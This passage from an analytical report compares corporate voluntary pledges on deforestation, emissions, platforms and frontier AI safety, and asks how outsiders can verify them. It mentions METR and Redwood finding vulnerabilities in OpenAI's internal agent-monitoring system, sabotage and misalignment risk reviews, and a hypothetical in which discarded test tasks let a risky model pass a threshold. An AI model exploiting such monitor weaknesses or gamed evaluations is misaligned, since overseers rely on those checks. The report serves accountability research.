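| Coffee | 47% | 5% |
| Rubber | 41% | 0% |
| Beef | 39% | 7% |
| Leather | 29% | 1% |

Some companies did improve. McDonald's reported that over half its volume was deforestation-free for three of its six commodities, up from one a year earlier, and Sainsbury's went from three to five out of nine. Forest 500 classed 19 companies as leaders, up from 16. But 168 companies had no deforestation commitment, the same number as the year before, and 24 of these had not published one since the ratings began in 2014. Fourteen companies had weakened or dropped commitments or left certification schemes. Nike, for example, removed pulp and paper from its public goals a year after promising to buy certified packaging.

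Palm oil has improved most over the longer term. The share of palm oil companies with a commitment rose from 52% in 2014 to 76% in 2023, according to Sustainable Brands' *Major Companies, Investors Still Blind to Their Role in Deforestation*, and has not changed since. Global Canopy credits public campaigns and well-established certification schemes for the improvement. The effect of Forest 500 is hard to separate from theirs.

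The conservation charity ZSL rates growers and traders in more detail, using up to 192 indicators. ZSL's *Palm oil assessment summary* (2025) gives 100 companies an average score of 49.5%. Of the 82 companies assessed on their own land, 54 had committed to zero deforestation, 43 gave evidence of monitoring deforestation and 25 disclosed how much they had found. Companies disclosed even less about their suppliers, with only 8 of 97 reporting what share of their supply had been verified as free of deforestation or conversion.

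WWF grades brands and retailers that buy palm oil. Their average score rose from 13.2 to 14.7 out of 24 in WWF's *Palm Oil Buyers Scorecard* (2024), but the companies report their own performance. More than half of the 285 companies WWF approached did not reply, according to WWF's *Shop sustainably to protect precious habitats* (2024). In the January 2020 edition, just over two-thirds of companies had promised to buy only certified palm oil by 2020, and only about 60% of those had done so, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen.

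### Platform scores

Ranking Digital Rights scores technology companies on what they disclose about privacy, free expression and how they govern both. Of the 14 companies in its *Data Explorer* (2025), Microsoft came first with 50%, followed by Alphabet with 49% and Meta with 47%. Amazon and the Russian company VK came last with 27%.

The leading companies' scores have fallen since 2017, largely because the test became stricter rather than because their conduct got worse. Microsoft went from 62% in 2017 to 50% in 2025, and Alphabet from 65% to 49%. Most of the drop came in 2020, when the raters added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms. Both companies' scores have barely changed since then.

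The raters also compared companies' scores in 2022 and 2025 on the same questions. Ten of 13 companies improved, most slightly, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025). Alibaba improved most, after introducing an employee whistleblower programme and explaining how its main algorithms work. The raters attribute this largely to a regulatory crackdown in China and pressure from international investors.

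X's score fell by nearly 15 points. As Twitter, it had scored 56% in 2022, the highest of the companies the raters compared. After Elon Musk took the company private, it stopped publishing transparency reports for a time and no longer disclosed who oversaw human rights. Years of good scores did not stop the new owner from making these changes.

### AI scores

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since 2024. The latest came out in July 2026.

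| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

Meta, which failed outright in the first edition, has improved most clearly. The institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders to find flaws that could lead to catastrophic harm. xAI got worse and, for the first time, did not answer the survey. Some of the lower grades may reflect two new indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents.

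Anthropic kept first place in the index after dropping its promise to pause. The reviewers objected, and the institute urged the company to restore the promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that companies had weakened their commitments, so the index at least drew attention to this. Missed corporate climate targets have rarely received that much coverage.

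The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded companies on the promises they made at the summit in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Just after the February 2025 deadline, it found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not fulfilled every part of their commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The criticism had limited effect on at least two companies, since xAI later dropped some of the limits in its draft framework and Mistral still has no framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

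### When two companies get the same score

Suppose a rater gives two palm oil buyers separate marks out of 100 for policy and conduct. Company A has an excellent policy but still buys from many suppliers that clear forest, so it gets 90 for policy and 30 for conduct. Company B has a thin policy but has dropped nearly all of its suppliers that clear forest, so it gets 30 for policy and 90 for conduct.

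| How the rater scores them | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 50%, conduct 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Policy 75%, conduct 25% | 75 | 45 |
| Policy 25%, conduct 75% | 45 | 75 |
| Policy 25%, conduct 75%, but B publishes no evidence of its conduct | 45 | 7.5 |

With equal weights the companies tie, though B has done far more for forests. Changing the weights can put either one ahead without any change in what the companies do. The third row uses Forest 500's weights, which favour B. But a rater that relies on public documents can't give B credit for conduct B has not disclosed, so in the last row B's mark for conduct drops to zero and it finishes far behind A.

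### Paper policies and conflicting grades

Forest 500 has had a similar problem. It promoted the Indonesian palm oil company PT Citra Borneo Indah to its leaders' group while noting in the same report that the company is linked to cases of non-compliance. It also made SIPEF a leader for the same year as the company's disputed peatland conversion in Sumatra.

ZSL warns users that policies "may not always translate into effective implementation on the ground". Raters have responded partly by asking for results. Forest 500 now records whether companies disclose how many hectares were deforested in their operations or supply chains, but only 15% of companies do for palm oil, and no more than 7% do for any other commodity. WWF's *Deforestation and Conversion-Free Palm Traders' Assessment 2025* (2025) grades traders on both their commitments and evidence that they have carried out their plans.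 Asking for results is an improvement, but companies can still leave out those that would embarrass them.

A company can also gain points without changing its main business, for example when its environmental rating rises after it announces a climate target. The AI Safety Index includes one indicator for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. The survey produces useful information, but a company could disagree with the call and still test its models carefully.

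Raters can also judge similar evidence differently. SaferAI gave Anthropic's safety framework 34%. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, gave Anthropic a B- in the same area. Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first for keeping its White House commitments, while the institute ranks Anthropic first overall. These ratings cover different periods and questions, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a company can advertise whichever suits it.

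Some of the differences in scores come from where a company is based. The institute acknowledged in 2025 that its index rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. It now gives reviewers a guide to Chinese rules, which should make the comparison fairer, but they still cannot grade safety work that a company keeps private.

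Raters also need money, often from donors who care about the outcome. The Future of Life Institute tries to limit bias by leaving the grades to outside experts and publishing the evidence they used. Irregular ratings can be just as much of a problem, because a company has less reason to fix a bad score if it doesn't know when the next one will come. The 2025 RDR Index was the first ranking of its kind in three years, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech* (2025). The project was then part of the World Benchmarking Alliance and has since become independent.

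### Scores or laws?

Scorecards make it easy to compare companies' promises and results from year to year. A reader can look up Nike's lost commitment or X's missing transparency reports without searching through old documents. Companies have also disclosed more over time. The share of Forest 500 companies that published no system for tracing their goods fell from 58% to 53% in a year.

The raters give much of the credit for that to the EU's deforestation law. Forest 500 found that 68 companies cited the law in public documents, 45 of them in connection with tracing goods. Global Canopy had already concluded, after ten years of ratings, that voluntary action "just doesn't cut it". But it campaigns for regulation, so it has some reason to prefer this explanation, and companies that cite the law may have had other reasons to act. The law also covers cattle, yet the share of beef companies with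 a tracing system stayed at 30%.

Leather may offer a better test. The share of leather companies with a tracing system rose from 29% to 33% in 2025, before the European Commission removed leather from the law. If Forest 500 keeps rating these companies and their progress stops, that would suggest the law had driven their progress more than the score had.

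## How far outsiders can check each kind of pledge

Outsiders can often detect a forest clearing without anyone's permission. They rely mostly on the company's own calculations for emissions, and they can check many promises about frontier AI only if the company gives them access. In 2026 Anthropic gave the evaluator METR unusually deep access to its research data, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

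### Five questions

To check a pledge, an outsider needs to know what to measure, what to compare it with and what result would break the promise. The outsider must also be able to see the evidence without the company's consent, and early enough for someone to act on it.

| | Forest clearing | Emissions | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Hectares of forest lost | Tonnes of greenhouse gas, mostly calculated from fuel and power use | A model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards |
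| Baseline | Forest standing on the cut-off date | Emissions in a base year, usually chosen by the company | A risk threshold written by the company |
| Who can see it without the company's consent | Anyone with satellite images | Anyone, for large industrial sites in the EU's carbon market; otherwise hardly anyone | Anyone can test a released model; for internal models, only authorities with legal powers |
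| How soon | Within days to about a year | Usually months after the year ends | At release, or never if the model stays internal |
| What counts as a breach | Buying from land cleared after the cut-off date | Emissions above the target in the target year | Going ahead despite a risk that the company itself considers intolerable |

### A 40-hectare clearing

Suppose a farmer in Mato Grosso cleared 40 hectares of Amazon forest in 2015, seven years after the soy moratorium's cut-off date, and planted soy there. The government's PRODES maps show the outline and year of the clearing, and the CAR register shows whose farm it is on. An NGO can combine them without asking the farmer or any trader. The violation is also hard to dispute, because the forest was there on the cut-off date and is now gone.

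A trader breaks its deforestation pledge only by buying from a farm that cleared forest. Satellite images can show the clearing but not who bought the crop, and sales records are private.

Cattle are harder to follow because they move. A calf may be born on a ranch that cleared forest in 2020, then sold a year later to a ranch that has cleared none and fattens it for slaughter. A slaughterhouse that checks only its direct supplier will find no problem. Brazil requires permits for moving cattle, so the journey is recorded, but the public generally can't look up the records.

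Silos mix soy from many farms, so the beans can no longer be traced to the farm that grew them. A farmer on the moratorium's list could also deliver soy under a neighbour's name. A buyer might notice if the quantities were implausible. For example, if the neighbour harvests 3.5 tonnes per hectare from 500 hectares, the farm can produce about 1,750 tonnes, so deliveries of 2,500 tonnes would be suspicious. Only the buyers have the figures for this check, and a farmer could still avoid detection by splitting deliveries among several of them.

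The soy traders' working group ignored clearings under 25 hectares, so a farmer could have cleared 40 hectares of forest in two separate 20-hectare patches without getting onto the list.

### A company that uses more power and reports lower emissions

Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions, those from the electricity and heat they buy, in two ways. The location-based method multiplies a company's power use by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted for, so a company that buys certificates from a zero-carbon source such as a wind farm can count electricity as zero-carbon.

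Suppose a company used 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2020 and 120,000 in 2025. The grid emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in both years. In 2025 the company bought certificates for 90,000 megawatt-hours.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (MWh) | 100,000 | 120,000 | +20% |
| Covered by certificates (MWh) | 0 | 90,000 | |
| Location-based emissions (tonnes) | 40,000 | 48,000 | +20% |
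| Market-based emissions (tonnes) | 40,000 | 12,000 | −70% |

The market-based figure for 2025 is the 30,000 megawatt-hours without certificates multiplied by 0.4. A stricter calculation would multiply them by more than 0.4, because other customers have already claimed some of the grid's clean electricity.

If the company had promised to halve its Scope 2 emissions by 2025, it would have met that target under one method and missed it badly under the other, though neither figure is false. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard most companies follow, requires them to report both figures where such certificates are available, but lets them choose one for their target. A reader who finds both figures can therefore see that the certificates produced the whole improvement.

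Neither figure shows whether buying the certificates reduced anyone's emissions. If the wind farm would have run anyway, the purchase only gave the buyer the right to claim its power.

An outsider also has to trust the figure of 120,000 megawatt-hours, since the electricity bills are private. An auditor with access to the bills could check it fairly easily. Scope 3 emissions are harder to check, even for an auditor, because they depend on estimates from suppliers and customers.

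### A risk limit that the company sets itself

An AI company might promise not to release a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose the company counts a model as that dangerous if it completes more than 20% of a set of 50 tasks. Its new model completes 14, or 28%. The company's scientists then conclude that ten of the tasks were badly designed and remove them. The model had completed eight of those ten, so its score falls to 6 out of 40, or 15%, and the company releases it.

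The scientists may have been right about the ten tasks, but someone who reads only the final score can't judge that and may not know there was an earlier score. The company could also have kept all 50 tasks and raised the limit to 30%, which the Seoul commitments allow if it explains the change publicly.

Outsiders can still check some AI promises by themselves.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it alone? | Evidence needed |
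|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | The document and its date |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | The dates of the release and the report |
| Test a model before staff start using it | No | Dated test records, and the date staff got access |
| Keep model weights secure | No | Access logs, security tests and incident records |
| Stay below risk thresholds | No | Full test results, including discarded ones, and records of the decision |

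This is why critics could immediately point out that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, while outsiders can't tell how well most companies protect their model weights. The promises in the lower half of the table also matter more for safety, since a company can publish a framework on time and then ignore it.

Outsiders can test a model's safeguards once it is on sale, though by then the company's own staff may have been using it for months. If a researcher gets dangerous instructions out of the model, that is strong evidence that the safeguards failed. A failed attempt is weaker evidence of safety, because somebody else may try harder.

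Even with better technical tools, outsiders will still need AI companies to cooperate. *Beyond Training* examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, such as tracking who sends them requests. It rated commercial technology as already available for 15 of them, but those ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates.

### Third-party compliance reviews

A company could let an independent reviewer check whether it follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how this could be done and distinguishes these reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company with very lax thresholds could easily pass a compliance review.

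The proposal includes three versions of a review. The least and most demanding differ a great deal.

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with experts in the field |
| Evidence | Published policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code |
| Method | Compare the company with the framework as written | Turn the framework into a detailed list of controls and check each one |
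| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| If the company falls short | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The public would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version about whether the company kept its promises. With the comprehensive version, reviewers could find the tasks removed in the example above if the company had kept the earlier results.

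Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance partly because people behave more carefully when they know an audit is coming. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers, though others may censor themselves. Rivals would benefit from knowing what the reviewed company is doing, because some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if competitors have already released equally risky models.

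Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when the proposal came out. Most of the outside reviews METR has published since then instead assessed whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claims about risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. It also shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 for METR's review of March 2026.

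In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published, but METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

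METR sometimes had much less information. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on benchmark scores and answers supplied by Anthropic, along with ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but did neither.

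A single outside review can find problems without confirming that the company fixed them. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

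### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment went much further, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and prepare safeguards.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The data included forecasts for a future model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

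Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but called that estimate very uncertain.

The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Part of the uncertainty comes from the baseline. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, the later speed-up looks larger than it is, much as a base year with unusually high emissions makes later cuts look larger under a climate target.

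Readers can't check much of the rest. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe.

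Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped one planned check, of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The main weakness of access by consent is that the company can remove topics from a review after it has started.

### What METR said about Anthropic's own report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but said the speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less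 than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model crosses the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

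Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed.

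This dispute would have been hard to settle even if every document had been public, because a measured speed-up somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9 can't show on which day a company passed the threshold of 2. But without METR's access, the public would not have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to that threshold.

### Which secrets could an auditor keep?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both are good reasons not to publish certain documents, but they don't justify withholding them from an auditor.

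The danger of misuse is easier to deal with. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain dangerous information, and so may a description of how to get around the model's safeguards. An auditor can read both in confidence and publish whether the model passed. The public loses little, because most readers could not assess the technical details.

Commercial secrecy is more difficult. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other labs how to speed up. That would be harmful, including for safety. A confidential audit avoids this, but readers then have to trust the auditor's judgement, and a redaction made to protect a trade secret could hide something embarrassing. It helps if the auditor can say publicly whether each redaction was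 justified. Anthropic has now agreed to this for METR and has limited future redactions to narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

Companies also worry that reviewers will leak information or attract thieves. A study cited by Homewood and colleagues found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR has been a target itself. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and others later tried to reach METR's internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information but calls both incidents near-misses.

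The best way to let outsiders check the evidence is to keep it at the company. Reviewers can work in a secure room while the company logs which files they open, and METR's staff now use laptops and offices that Anthropic provides. An auditor doesn't need a copy of a model's weights to test whether someone could steal them.

Some facts need little secrecy. A company could publish the dates when it finished testing a model and when its staff began using it without revealing how it built the model. It could probably also publish the rough share of its computing power that goes to safety research, the subject of the check that Anthropic cancelled.

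A confidential audit is only as reliable as its auditor is independent. The RSPO has faced this problem for years because growers pay their own auditors. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One of its other partners, the consultancy Accenture, helps businesses adopt AI and so has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that build it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no settled standard for what they should see.

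Anthropic compares the evaluators in its offices to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. A bank can't send its examiners away, but METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. In the meantime, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks lawmakers should use their subpoena power to read METR's full report.

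## Which conditions went with pledges that held

No single condition separates the pledges that held from those that failed. Outside monitoring and a real penalty seem to have mattered most for whether a pledge changed anything, while low cost and a supportive government mattered more for how long it lasted. The Soy Moratorium had nearly all of these advantages but still collapsed once Brazilian states made membership expensive.

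### The seven cases side by side

Palm oil has two rows in this table because certification and the traders' own policies worked differently. Many entries are judgement calls, especially those on cost.

| Pledge | Few firms control the market | Precise rule with a date | Independent monitoring | Automatic commercial penalty | Cheap to keep | Role of the state | How long it lasted | Measured effect |
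|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on farms | Mostly | Federal support, hostile states | 2006–2026 | About 35% less clearing of soy-suitable forest |
| Consumer Goods Forum target | No | A date but no clear rule | No | No | No | Little either way | 2010–2020, missed | Not measured |
| RSPO certification | No | Yes, with gaps until 2018 | Partly, as growers pay the auditors | Partly | Often | Tighter rules on clearing | Still running | A third less clearing on certified plantations |
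| Traders' palm oil policies | Yes | Partly | Yes, by NGOs | Partly | Often | Tighter rules on clearing | Since 2013 | None detected |
| Company emissions targets for 2020 | No | Yes | Rarely | No | Varied | Varied | 61% met, 8% missed, 31% lapsed | Not measured |
| Net-zero alliances | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | US hostility | Under five years for banks and insurers | None detected on bank lending |
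| EU disinformation code | Yes | Partly | Since 2025 | No | Varied | EU support, US hostility | Since 2018, much reduced in 2025 | Not measured |
| Christchurch Call and GIFCT | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Support | Since 2019 | Not measured |

Researchers have measured a reduction in harm for only two of the rows, the Soy Moratorium and RSPO certification. The four rows marked "not measured" have no reliable counterfactual, so a pledge can last for years without anyone knowing whether it reduces harm.

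### Testing each condition

The best evidence for **monitoring** comes from within the Soy Moratorium. The traders made the same promise across the whole Amazon, but it had no detectable effect on land that was neither monitored nor registered. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between pledges, because the crop, the companies and the country were the same. Monitoring was not enough for palm oil, where campaigners watch growers by satellite but the traders' policies had no detectable effect. GIFCT, by contrast, has lasted without any outside check on its database.

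A **penalty** is stronger when more buyers enforce it. A soy farm on the traders' list lost access to companies that handled about 90% of the Amazon crop, while a suspended palm oil grower can often find another mill. In both cases the penalty falls on suppliers, not on the companies that made the promise. RSPO certification comes closest to penalizing the company itself, since a grower that fails its audits can't sell its oil as certified.

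**Market concentration** made the soy penalty effective, but it had little effect elsewhere. Only 32 groups own the Indonesian refineries that researchers counted, and a few companies run the largest online platforms. The platform companies still dropped almost a third of their measures against disinformation at once.

Nearly a third of companies with emissions targets for 2020 stopped reporting, even though they had a precise rule and a date. The Consumer Goods Forum had a date but never settled how to tell whether members had met the target. A clear rule makes a breach easier to spot, but somebody has to look for it and care. A clear rule can also put companies off signing, as the disinformation code suggests.

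**Low cost** helped both the soy traders and GIFCT. Farmers could expand onto 9.7 to 15 million hectares of land that others had cleared before the cut-off date, according to Rausch and colleagues, so the Amazon's soy area more than tripled with little direct clearing of forest. The Consumer Goods Forum's members had a harder job because they had to trace ingredients through several layers of suppliers. The net-zero alliances are a counterexample. Their member banks do not appear to have changed their lending, so keeping the pledge cost them little, but membership became a legal and political liability.

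**State hostility** preceded the collapse of the soy pact and of the banks' and insurers' alliances. The soy case is especially informative because little else had changed. In 2025 the traders still had their market share, cut-off date and monitoring system, although Europe had become a less important customer.

State support has a more mixed record. The disinformation code shrank just as the EU gave it legal weight, and the Consumer Goods Forum missed its target even though no government tried to block its effort.

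### Why the pattern may mislead

Companies may choose pledges they can keep. Palm oil growers mostly certified plantations with little forest left, and the typical emissions target for 2020 was modest. In such cases, companies may have signed and complied because compliance was cheap, and the pledge itself may have changed very little.

Pledges that last also get studied more. Researchers had ten years of satellite data to judge the soy pact, but loan records for only about two years after most banks joined the net-zero alliance. A pledge that collapses early leaves less time for an effect to appear, so short-lived pledges may look less effective than they were.

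Public policy also helped reduce forest clearing. In the Amazon, the soy pact accounts for only a quarter of the fall in clearing on soy-suitable land, and in Indonesia, the government froze new licences.

Eight hand-picked cases, counting the AI companies' commitments, can't separate the effects of the six conditions. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. The soy pact had nearly all of them, so its success doesn't show which ones it could have done without. The cases also don't show whether adding a missing condition, such as a penalty, would have made a failed pledge hold.

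### Responsible Care, a pledge without penalties

Studies of many companies within one industry can answer some of these questions better. King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, by following 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

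The study tested two views of how such a programme works. Some scholars thought it could succeed without formal penalties because executives would be embarrassed in front of their peers at meetings if they lagged behind, new values would spread, and companies would learn from one another how to cut pollution more cheaply. Others expected poor performers to join for the good reputation and then do as little as possible. Members assessed their own progress every year and no outsider had to check it, so it could be hard to tell which companies were still polluting heavily.

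Members improved no faster than non-members, which fits the second view better. But King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later, or that clean ones left to avoid being associated with them. Their models also explained very little of the variation in how fast companies improved, partly because emissions often drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may also have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more accurately.

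King and Lenox suggest another reason for the disappointing result. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, but a chemical company's pollution hurts the company mainly through the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect through better public relations instead of less pollution. Something similar may have happened with the banks' alliance, whose members got better environmental ratings without any measurable change in their lending.

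The chemical industry later tightened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox's data end before these changes, so their results don't show whether the stricter version worked.

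### Clubs and the threat of law

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary programmes as clubs. Members take on extra obligations, such as better pollution controls, and in return get a reputation that outsiders can't use. Few companies join if the rules are very strict, but if enforcement is lax, members can enjoy the reputation without meeting their obligations.

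Potoski and Prakash tested this on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits but has fairly weak penalties. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Together with the Responsible Care study, this suggests that an outside audit can help even when penalties are weak. The two programmes also differed in other ways, so the audits may not explain the whole difference in results.

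Club theory accounts well for the growth of GIFCT, where joining gives a company access to a useful database. It also helps explain why the net-zero alliances fell apart so quickly. Once membership brought lawsuits and official inquiries, these outweighed the benefit to members' reputations.

Another theory holds that companies regulate themselves properly only when a government is ready to regulate them if they don't. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy". King and Lenox cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear operators, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. But nuclear power also had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between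 them, so the regulator may not be the only reason the institute succeeded.

The contrast between the demanding Dutch agreements with industry and the easy German one also fits this theory. King summarised this kind of research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that effective programmes rely on pressure from NGOs or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

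The threat of new laws doesn't always help pledges hold, though. Responsible Care fell short even though chemical companies had good reason to fear new rules after Bhopal. Emissions targets for 2020 also lapsed more often in countries with stricter climate rules.

### Joint pledges and antitrust law

A company runs little antitrust risk when it sets its own target, but companies that make a joint pledge can be accused of collusion, as both the soy traders and the financial firms were.

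| | Brazil: Soy Moratorium | United States: net-zero alliances |
|---|---|---|
| What the firms agreed | Not to buy from listed farms | To set separate climate targets |
| Main accusation | A buyers' cartel | Asset managers jointly held down coal output |
| Result in court | Supreme Court upheld the pact | Most claims may proceed; one firm settled |
| Other official pressure | Loss of tax benefits | State blacklists and demands for information |
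| What the firms did | Most left before the ruling | Many left without a ruling |

The soy pact was much closer to a boycott than the banks' separate targets were, yet the traders won in court seven months after most of them had left the pact. In both countries, companies left because of what officials could do to them before the courts ruled, and the strength of the legal case against them seems to have mattered less.

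The US government has taken different sides in these disputes. In 2025 it backed the states suing asset managers over coal. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative objected to Mato Grosso's law against the soy pact, saying the law removed private incentives to curb deforestation and gave Brazil an unfair trade advantage. Rausch and colleagues report that this finding was part of the legal basis for a 25% tariff determination against Brazil.

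### Could AI developers agree to slow down?

An agreement between AI companies to pause development would restrict output much more directly than a climate target. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A court might put a pause in that category.

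Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety as one. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more lenient where the possible harm is catastrophic, but Felstead notes that a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this pause. It is low if each company decides for itself, because there is no agreement, and highest under a formal pact. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere in between, because one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

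Commitments, notification and penalties for defecting would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

This became a dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together and asking the US government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that developers did not need to wait for one. Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making paid subscriptions less valuable.

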